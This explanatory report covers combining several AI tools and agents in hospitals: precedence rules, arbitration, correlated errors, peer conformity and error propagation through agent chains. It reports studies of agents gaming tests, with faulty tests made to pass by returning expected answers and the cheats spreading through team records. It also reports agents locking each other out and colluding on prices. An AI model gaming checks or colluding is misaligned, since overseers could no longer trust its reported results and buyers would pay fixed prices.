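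The researchers gave the agents incompatible instructions and enough access to lock each other out, so the experiment does not show how often such conflicts occur in offices or hospitals. But they based the test on behaviour they had seen in real use, and two departments could easily give their agents contradictory tasks.

Coordination worked much better when the agents did not depend on each other's work. In another experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. Using Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. This comparison overstates the group's advantage because the group processed about four times as much text and made about half of its discoveries outside the parts of the code that the independent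 agents were told to search. Within those parts, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would find more than using either alone.

When groups of 10 to 80 agents worked together for 12 hours to build a game, the games were all poor. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this mostly by each keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on each other's files and still got most of their changes accepted. Naming one agent as chief executive made little difference.

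Agents also interfered with each other when their instructions did not conflict. In one run, agents competing for a limited computer system sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Agreement between agents is not always desirable either. When three to eight agents sold goods in a simulated market with a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched prices to the penny.

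### Four ways to settle a conflict

A precedence rule, fixed in advance, determines which recommendation staff follow when tools conflict. Applying the rule takes almost no effort, but clinicians must first agree which harm matters more, and someone has to review the rule whenever a tool changes. The rule is most dangerous when people disagree about what it is.

A mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002 shows why it matters to decide which recommendation prevails when two conflict. An air traffic controller told the crew of a Tupolev passenger jet to descend because a Boeing cargo plane was approaching. Seconds later, the two planes' automatic collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate with each other, directed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed their system, so both planes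 descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation named two immediate causes of the collision in its 2004 report: the controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the advice of the collision-avoidance system. It also found that the international, national and company rules on using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now tell pilots to follow the system even if a controller contradicts it. This resolves the conflict because the same rule applies to both crews, and the two systems' instructions reliably separate the planes only if both crews follow them. A hospital's rule likewise has to be the same for the doctor, the nurse and the pharmacist.

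A clear rule can still be wrong for a patient its writers did not anticipate. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* describes a nurse in Nevada whose emergency patient triggered a sepsis alert. The hospital's protocol called for a large dose of fluid, but the nurse realised the patient was on dialysis. A supervisor told the nurse to follow the protocol anyway, and the patient got a slower infusion only after a doctor intervened.

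Giving each action a single owner works well when agents share an object. For example, only one agent or person may assign beds, and everyone else sends requests. The software should enforce this through access rights, because an instruction alone may have little effect, as the game's chief executives showed. In the migration experiment, a single owner for the program would probably have received three incompatible requests and exposed the contradiction before any damage. This arrangement slows work, especially when the owner is unavailable, and the owner may lack information that the others have. It also doesn't ensure that separate pieces of work fit together. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents rarely clashed over files, but their games were still bad.

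A third option is an arbitrating model, which reads both outputs and chooses between them. It can work at any hour, but it needs the same upkeep as an alert consolidator. It typically fails by giving a confident answer that hides the disagreement. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* recommends that when agents make incompatible claims about a finding or diagnosis, the system should show the conflict to a clinician.

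In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents supported the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents supported the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. This suggests that an arbitrating model should receive the patient's data as well as the tools' conclusions.

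In the other experiment, an agent relied on four sources, one of which sometimes gave false information. As it did so more often, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An arbitrating model may similarly rely on a faulty tool unless someone tells it how reliable each tool is. Letting several models vote doesn't solve this if they make the same mistakes, as "Judging how much agreement between tools is worth" explains.

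When the stakes are high, conflicts are usually escalated to a person, and breast screening shows how much work this can add. In Warren and colleagues' study, replacing one radiologist with AI raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%. Total reading time still fell by 36% to 44%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study, also found 46.4% fewer first-stage readings and 60.3% more arbitrations. Those savings came from removing a reader, whereas every escalation is extra work on a ward that adds a second AI tool, because no one is removed.

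Escalations can be quick, though. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in the GEMINI study, an AI tool sent 1,345 mammograms for an extra human review. About 90% of these reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds. They led to 55 recalls and 11 cancer diagnoses. With a stricter threshold, the tool would have sent only 896 mammograms and still caught 10 of the 11 cancers, so the hospital should adjust the threshold before hiring more arbitrators.

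The person may also settle the conflict wrongly, as with the 93 overruled cancers. Experience doesn't necessarily correct this. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors an AI system that wrongly classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. Both groups responded equally, but the doctors struggled to learn this from the series of patients they treated.

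Clinicians interviewed in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) also worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with an AI recommendation, especially one that stays in the patient's record. When two recorded recommendations conflict, the doctor has to go against one or both. A written rule about which tool takes precedence at least gives the doctor a documented reason for the choice.

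### Writing the rule for fluids

Suppose the 74-year-old patient weighs 70 kg. The sepsis alert suggests 30 ml of fluid per kilogram over three hours, or 2,100 ml, while the kidney advice limits fluid to 1,000 ml in that time. The two recommendations conflict only after the first 1,000 ml, so the rule can let treatment begin at once and leave the doctor to decide about the rest.

A hospital might write it as follows. (The volumes and times are for illustration, and the hospital's own sepsis and kidney specialists would have to set them.)

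1. This rule applies when the sepsis alert suggests fluid and the kidney-injury model advises limiting it for the same patient.
2. If the patient is on dialysis or has severe heart failure, nobody gives a standard dose. A doctor examines the patient within five minutes and chooses the first dose. This clause overrides clause 3.
3. If the patient has low blood pressure or other signs of shock, the nurse gives 500 ml at once. The kidney advice does not delay this dose.
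4. If there are no signs of shock, staff follow the kidney advice until a doctor has examined the patient.
5. After each 500 ml, the treating doctor checks blood pressure, breathing and urine output before ordering more.
6. Beyond 1,000 ml, the treating doctor decides and records the reason. If the doctor does not respond within ten minutes, the nurse calls the senior doctor on duty.
7. Any nurse or doctor may stop the fluid if the patient's breathing gets worse.
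8. Neither tool may place or cancel an order for fluid.

The rule combines three of the four methods: clauses 2 to 4 set precedence, clause 8 leaves the action to a human, and clause 6 escalates the hardest part of the decision. The sepsis advice prevails at the start because untreated shock can kill within hours and also deprives the kidneys of blood. Clause 2 must state that it overrides clause 3 because a dialysis patient in shock meets both conditions. Otherwise, a nurse and a doctor could both follow the rule and do different things.

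The patient's blood pressure is 85/50, so the nurse gives 500 ml of fluid under clause 3. The doctor finds some improvement and orders another 500 ml. After that, the patient's blood pressure is still low, she is producing little urine, and her breathing is slightly faster. The doctor stops the fluid, starts a vasopressor and records why. The patient has received less than half of what the sepsis alert suggested, but the kidney advice did not delay her first dose.

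The two tools may send their messages at different times. If the kidney warning arrives while fluid is running, it should prompt the doctor to make the next check early, but it should not automatically cancel the order. The screen should show both recommendations in one message, with their sources and the clause that applies, so that nobody has to look up the rule during an emergency.

Before the tools go live, the hospital can give a nurse and a doctor the same twenty past cases and ask each to apply the rule separately. Any case where they choose different actions points to a clause that needs rewriting.

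## Judging how much agreement between tools is worth

When two tools agree, no precedence rule applies and nobody calls an arbitrator, so an error that both make can easily go unnoticed. Agreement is good evidence only if the tools tend to make different mistakes. Often they make the same mistakes, called common-cause errors, because they share data (such as one faulty blood result), a model, instructions or a source.

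### What a shared cause does to a second opinion

Suppose two tools each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and both are right in 81%. When they agree, they are wrong about one time in 82.

Now suppose that half of each tool's errors come from a shared cause. Safety engineers calculate the effect with the beta-factor model, which Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, apply to groups of AI agents. It splits each tool's error rate *q* into a shared part, which strikes every tool at once, and a separate part. If a fraction *β* of the errors is shared, the shared cause strikes in *c* = *βq* = 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each tool errs independently with probability *r*, which must keep its total error rate at 10%:

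*r* = (*q* − *c*) / (1 − *c*) = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526

Both tools are wrong if the shared cause strikes, or if it doesn't and each errs separately:

*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*² = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² = 5.3%

A majority of three is wrong when at least two tools are. With independent errors, this happens in 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 2.8% of cases. With the shared cause, the figure is

*c* + (1 − *c*)[3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³] = 5.8%

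| | Independent errors | Half from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools both wrong | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Two tools agree: chance they are wrong | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Majority of three wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Majority of five wrong | 0.9% | 5.1% |

Agreement still lowers the chance of error here from 10% to about 6%, but anyone who assumed the tools were independent would expect 1%. Adding more tools with the same weakness barely helps, because they can't bring the error rate below 5%.

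A hospital can also use the model to estimate how often the shared cause occurs. If it has tried two tools on the same past cases and knows the right answers, the share of cases affected by the shared cause is *c* = (*J* − *q*₁*q*₂) / *R*, where *J* is the share both tools got wrong and *R* is the share both got right.

For example, *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compared an AI tool with radiologists on mammograms from 454 cases in which a breast cancer survivor developed cancer in the other breast. The tool missed 183 of the cancers and the radiologists missed 211. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed about 85 of the same cancers, but the actual number was 145. By the formula, about 133 of these shared misses had a common cause, which is nearly three-quarters of the tool's misses. The cause is probably that some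 tumours barely show on a mammogram. Doctors used other means, such as ultrasound and MRI, to find the cancers that the radiologists had missed.

### How often language models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested over 350 language models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33% agreement. In a larger dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

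Neither figure measures how often two models are wrong at the same time, because both leave out every question that at least one model got right. Some of the agreement may also come from wrong options that would tempt people too. Still, more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so better models may not be better at checking each other.

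Newer studies measure the effect on whole groups. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. If the average correlation between their errors is *φ*, *k* judges are worth *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*] independent votes. At a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth 2.6.

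When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of the judges' errors are debatable, though, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a large group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). The pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Voting cannot correct these failures, because no model in the group has the right answer.

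At least one model answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions correctly. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions, every model was wrong on 10 of them. A multiple-choice test may therefore greatly overstate how well tools perform when they write free text, such as drafts of clinical notes.

### A vote among three models

Tunctürk and colleagues tested voting on a task where mistakes could be dangerous. Their software takes the name of a chemical structure, finds the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, and extracts the official hazard statements. One agent finds the page, a second turns it into images, and a third reads them. The researchers tested only the third step, using saved pages for nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol.

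Three different models read each page ten times. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the hazard statements on the official page. The voting software kept each statement that a majority of the models reported.

| | Wrong answers | Substances with any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0 of 9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 1 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 3 of 9 |
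| Majority vote | 1 of 90 | 1 of 9 |

(Server errors had cost Gemini three answers.)

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, so it worked well as protection for a user who might otherwise have picked Qwen. But a user who ran only GPT-5-mini would have had no errors.

Majority voting among three models can do worse than the best model alone, because the two weaker models can outvote it. All the failures involved substances with several hazard statements, on which Gemini failed in 10% of runs and Qwen in 43%. If those errors were independent, both models would fail together in about 4% of runs, and the vote would fail in those runs even if the third model were perfect. At these rates, voting would improve on the best model only if that model failed in more than about 8% of runs.

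Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, although about three such runs would be expected if they failed independently. Gemini's failures all came from one substance, and Qwen's came from three others. This could easily be luck, since the chance of no overlap among the seven substances with several hazard statements was 4 in 7.

The voting step can also fail. If it does so with probability *v*, and the models' joint errors defeat the vote with probability *Φ*, the whole system fails with probability

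*v* + (1 − *v*)*Φ*

A vote's overall failure rate can never be lower than *v*, the failure rate of the voting step, however many models vote. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that 80% of requests would involve several hazard statements and that the voting step would fail once in 1,000 times. On those assumptions, they estimated a failure rate of 3.6% to 6.2% for the vote, 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini alone and 8.2% to 12.6% for Gemini alone. If the voting step failed 5% of the time, the vote's failure rate would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, little better than Gemini alone.

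The 5% is hypothetical, but the vote's one actual failure did come from its own rules. After a server error lost Gemini's answer for acetone, the software required the other two models to agree, and they didn't because Qwen had left out a hazard statement. Anyone setting up a vote should test what it does when a tool is unavailable.

Nine substances are too few to settle whether voting is better or worse than the best model. Having a model read the same page ten times shows how much its answers vary, but gives little evidence of how it would do on another substance. When the researchers counted each substance once, the ranges for the estimated failure rates widened to between 0.4% and 34% for GPT-5-mini and between 5% and 41% for the vote. They also picked the substances for convenience, and the models may have remembered some of the classifications from training instead of reading them.

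However, larger studies had similar results. Kohli's panel beat its best judge by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset but lost by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. Chen tested all 455 possible trios from 15 models and found that a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on hard questions, and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. A hospital should therefore compare any vote with its best single tool, not with the average.

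### How tools lose their independence

In the studies above, each model answered without seeing the others' answers. In many workflows, however, one tool reads a record that includes another tool's answer, so an error in that answer can lead both tools to the same wrong conclusion.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured how strong this effect is in 23 models. Each model first answered alone. For each question it got right, the researchers then told it that other models had chosen a particular wrong answer.

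| Type of question | Switched after one wrong peer | Switched after four wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Difficult science, multiple choice | 36.5% | 54.8% |
| Factual recall, free text | 42.5% | 71.0% |

Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses. But even among the multiple-choice answers that one wrong peer did not change, four wrong peers changed 14.7% of those on general knowledge and 34.4% of those on science.

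If the science figure for one peer applied to the two tools with 10% error rates, both would be wrong in about 4% of cases instead of 1%, even with no change to either tool. The second tool would be wrong by itself in 10% of the first tool's errors, and would switch to the wrong answer in 36.5% of the rest.

Telling a model to be more sceptical doesn't solve this, because it also makes the model less willing to accept a correction. Hussain and Nielbo tested several published methods. The best one helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their right general-knowledge answers, but made them accept 15.3 points fewer right answers from peers. Asking models to reason through the question first improved both, though only in subjects where they could reliably work out the answer. Reasoning first offers little protection for a fact that a tool can only recall, such as a patient's allergy.

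Whether a model adopts other models' answers also depends on who it is told they come from. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models a wrong answer on which seven peers agreed. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.7% when a label put the peers in the model's own group and 7.6% when it put them in another group. Even the meaningless labels "blue" and "green" had an effect. Step-by-step reasoning halved the rate for unlabelled peers and removed most of the effect of the labels. If a tool has to see another's answer, it seems sensible to hide which tool gave it.

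Agents can copy misconduct as well as answers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths running on the same OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by making the faulty test pass, for example by returning the answer the test expected. The instructions forbade this kind of cheating.

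| What the agents saw (from several experiments) | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Every agent on the team had read that sentence, so it was a common cause separate from the record.

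In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that was already accepted in the record.

These results don't apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record), but the difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

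The experiments show that cheating can spread between agents, so an auditor who sees sixteen agents reach the same result may have only one independent opinion if the agents could read each other's work. The experiments don't show how often cheating starts in an office, because every task contained a deliberately faulty test and most experiments began with a planted cheat.

### When combining tools helps

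The best evidence for combining opinions comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 2,133 written medical cases, 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians, and lists of likely diagnoses from five language models. The physicians and models answered separately. Software then matched different names for the same disease and added up the votes, giving more weight to more accurate sources and to diagnoses near the top of a list.

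Mixed groups of physicians and models outperformed individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Adding a single physician improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, a physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were less likely to name the same disease than two models were.

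The models date from 2024 or earlier, and physicians may have less to add to newer ones. The cases were chosen partly for their teaching value, so Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. They did not test whether doctors who saw the combined list would make better decisions.

Breast screening provides evidence from real patients. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reports that adding an AI tool to two radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD trial raised the number of cancers found from 4.50 to 4.84 per 1,000 women, while the share of women recalled rose only from 2.93% to 3.1%. Replacing one of the radiologists with AI is less certain to help. One radiologist with AI did at least as well as two radiologists in that trial, but found slightly fewer cancers in another study (8.12 per 1,000, compared with 8.60).

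Using different data is probably the most valuable way to make tools independent, because two tools that read the same poor image or blood sample can both be misled by it. For a patient whose mammogram is hard to read, an ultrasound is likely to add more than a second reading of the same mammogram. In the sepsis example, a repeat blood test would be a better check on the first result than another model that uses that result.

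Different models help too, but a different brand name is not enough. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. In one of their tests, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method of reading the judgements it rose slightly. The first term explains why: swapping in a less accurate model can cancel the benefit of a more independent one.

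Even tools from competing suppliers can have much in common. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial tools on 1,707 chest X-rays. Both use the same type of neural network and learned from images that radiologists had labelled. But one found more fractures, lung nodules and fluid around the lungs, while the other was less likely to report these wrongly. A hospital should therefore measure the value of their agreement separately for each finding.

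It is better to choose models by how they behave. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models wrote by compressing pairs of their answers to the same prompts, since answers with similar patterns compress better together. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones than equally capable groups.

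Asking one model the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking different models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, concludes from 265,000 answers that a model's agreement with itself is not, on its own, a reliable measure of confidence. When Chen compared the two approaches, three models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best model by about 3 percentage points on one test, but their advantage on a maths test could have been due to chance.

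The last condition is that each tool, and ideally the clinician, gives a first answer without access to the others' answers. The software should store these first answers unchanged. The tools and clinician can then discuss the case or exchange reasons, which often brings a mistake to light. If the log shows that the second tool had already received the first one's answer, the hospital should not count its agreement as an independent opinion.

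## Catching errors before one tool passes them to the next

Some tools have to use another tool's output. A billing tool works from the scribe's note, and the drug-interaction checker works from the medicine list. Suppose a workflow has five such steps, and each does its own part correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, all five steps are right in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵).

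That figure is too low if later steps repair errors. Suppose each step after the first also corrects half of the errors it receives. If a share *e* of results is wrong after one step, the share after the next is

0.5*e* + 0.05(1 − *e*)

With repairs, 91% of results are right after five steps, and more steps would hardly change this. Without repairs, a twenty-step workflow would be right only 36% of the time.

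The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally serious and equally easy to notice. A later step can make an error worse, as when one missing drug affects every later prescription, or hide it by restating a wrong number in a confident sentence.

### How often later agents repair an error

Agents often fail to check what they receive. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven agent systems into 14 types, in three groups: faults in the system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The systems failed 41% to 87% of the time, according to *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026). Those rates are out of date, because the models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, but the classification is still useful. *Coordination as an Architectural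 Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to a chain of agents making a forecast, where the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

A collection of failed runs can't show how often agents repair an error and go on to succeed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a more recent classification, covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer and states this limitation.

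In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents and studied whole chains, whether or not they succeeded. The agents answered questions on ten subjects and revised each other's answers. The researchers tracked individual claims, most of them false or unsupported. The next agent corrected 35.2% of these claims, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged, made 7.3% worse and deleted most of the rest. In the three-agent chains, the score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, because the agents sometimes removed correct details along with the false ones.

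Part of that improvement came from the choice of models. The reported averages show that the main runs always put GPT-5.3 first and Llama-3-70B, which had the lowest score for unsupported content, third. When GPT-5.3 went last instead, the final score was about 0.33, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5.3 alone. So later agents seem to repair errors, but less than the main result suggests.

Other evidence is mixed. Later steps caught most of the wrong information in Ma and colleagues' discount workflow. But Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in a chain, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In that study, a bad plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure.

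The information available to later agents may explain some of the difference. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, every agent received the original question and all the earlier answers. An agent that receives only its predecessor's summary has much less to check it against.

### One false figure in a financial report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents. A researcher agent extracts figures from a company's official filings, an analyst agent calculates changes and ratios, a writer agent turns them into a 300- to 500-word report, and a reviewer agent checks the report for consistency. Each agent after the first sees only the previous agent's text.

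In one example, the researcher agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst agent uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase over the previous year. The writer agent reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer agent, which does not have Boeing's filings, approves the report. A reader who doubts the 8.3% has to find the costs for both years and repeat the calculation. The report also explains a rise that nobody has verified.

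To measure this effect, Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the chain's answers to 140 questions. As soon as the researcher agent finished, software changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. All four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. At each stage, a GPT-4o judge looked for suspicious claims in the text without seeing the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

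| Text examined | Found by the judge | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher agent's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst agent's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer agent's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of the judge's decline came at the first handoff, when raw figures became calculations. The reviewer agent made little difference. In the final report, both detectors missed 82 of the 346 false figures (23.7%).

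Some of those 82 may not have been in the report at all. In a later experiment with a different model, 39% of the planted figures had disappeared from the final text even though nobody had checked it. A detector can't find a missing figure, but the table probably counts it as a miss. Singh and Pawar also don't report how often the judge flagged correct figures, so its 72.0% could have come with many false alarms.

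A better judge catches more of the false figures but still misses some. Singh and Pawar gave four other models the judge's task at the first stage, where the false figures are easiest to find. Llama-3-70B found 51.4% of them, and Qwen3.5-397B, the best, found 87.0%. All four were worse at finding false dollar amounts than false percentages. A false figure of $71.2 billion for Boeing's costs is plausible, and a model without the filing can't rule it out unless it has memorized the right number.

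### A final check compared with a check at every handoff

In the next experiment, the whole chain ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash under three conditions. The first had no checks. The second had a number-matching program at the end, which could flag a false figure but not change it. In the third, the same program checked the text at each of the three handoffs and added a note giving the next agent the correct value.

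| | No check | Final check | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (out of 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The checks at each handoff clearly worked. The comparison with the final check is less informative because that check could not change the report, so the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is probably due to chance. A hospital or bank could withhold a flagged report and return it to the first agent, but Singh and Pawar did not test that kind of final check.

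They describe the spread of errors with an escape-probability model. A false figure passes through four states: raw fact, calculation, prose and approved conclusion. At each boundary, it escapes the check with a certain probability, which they take from the share of planted figures that the check missed: 24.6% at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. The chance of escaping all three is then

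0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured survival was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding and to numbers that changed format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", which the program failed to match.

The multiplication is a bigger problem, because it is valid only if the second check catches about half of the figures that the first one missed. The first check flagged 261 figures and all three together flagged 266, so the later checks found only 5 of the 85 that the first had missed. Three copies of one check tend to miss the same errors, just as similar tools do. As a result, 23.1% of the figures got past all three checks, more than twice the predicted share. A smaller share survived, presumably because some of the missed figures dropped out of the text anyway.

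The 89.3% also makes late checks look worse than they are, because it is based on all 346 planted figures. Only about a quarter of those were still in the text at the third check, which flagged roughly 43% of them, compared with about 78% for the first check.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the first check is worth more than the other two combined. It did detect more errors than the other two, but they never ran the chain with the first check alone. After that check, 70.2% of the false figures were still in the analyst agent's text because the agent often failed to apply the correction. The share fell to 24.6% after the second check. That check found almost nothing new, but repeating the correction may have mattered.

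The checks reduced the quality score from 4.44 to 3.93. In 87 of the 266 flagged cases, the report dropped the false number without adding the correct one. Only one of the 266 flags was wrong, so false alarms did not cause the lower score. The score measured only whether the report was consistent with itself, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score well. The unchecked reports scored 4.16, and the final check did not change the text, so part of the apparent loss is probably noise. Singh and Pawar suggest giving the next agent the correct value directly instead of relying on it to follow a note.

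Stronger models have been released since. They may make fewer errors and follow corrections more reliably, so the percentages should not be applied to a current system. But even a stronger model can't compare a figure with a filing it never receives. The checks also already had reference values, which a real company would first have to extract from its documents. Singh and Pawar did not test errors smaller than 5%, and their program would have accepted any number within 2% of the right one.

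### Predicting which workflows pass errors on

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how each agent responds to bad input and use the results to predict how the whole system will respond. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), avoids the need to test every possible error in every workflow, which would take too long.

The researchers run the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A separate language model compares the two runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed. It gives four scores, covering factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance. From many such pairs, the researchers estimate two matrices (grids of numbers) for each agent:

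change in input = *A* × (changes in the original material and in earlier agents' outputs)

change in output = *M* × (change in input)

*A* describes how much of an upstream change reaches the agent, and *M* describes what the agent does with it. To predict the final result, the software starts with the measured change where the error enters and works through the agents in order, using each agent's predicted output as the next agent's input.

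With only one type of error, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose an error changes the first agent's input by 0.8, and the agent passes on half of the change, or 0.4. A second agent reads the first agent's output and passes on three-quarters of that change, or 0.3. A final agent reads both outputs and gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.5, so its answer changes by 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.31. If the second agent rejected the error completely, the answer would change by only 0.16. The calculation shows, before anyone improves an agent, how much the improvement could help.

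Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models and six types of workflow, including chains, votes and debates. Its predicted rankings of how strongly the systems responded had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the actual rankings, where 1 would be perfect. The best simpler method, which predicted the final change directly from the original one, had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.58. REPA's ranking correlation varied from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten sets of questions. It was hardly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26.

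The scores measure changes in the text, not the chance of a wrong answer, so a hospital could use such a method to decide which workflow to examine first, but not to estimate how many patients an error would affect. The scoring was not fully blind, because the model that did it received information about the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for models other than Qwen.

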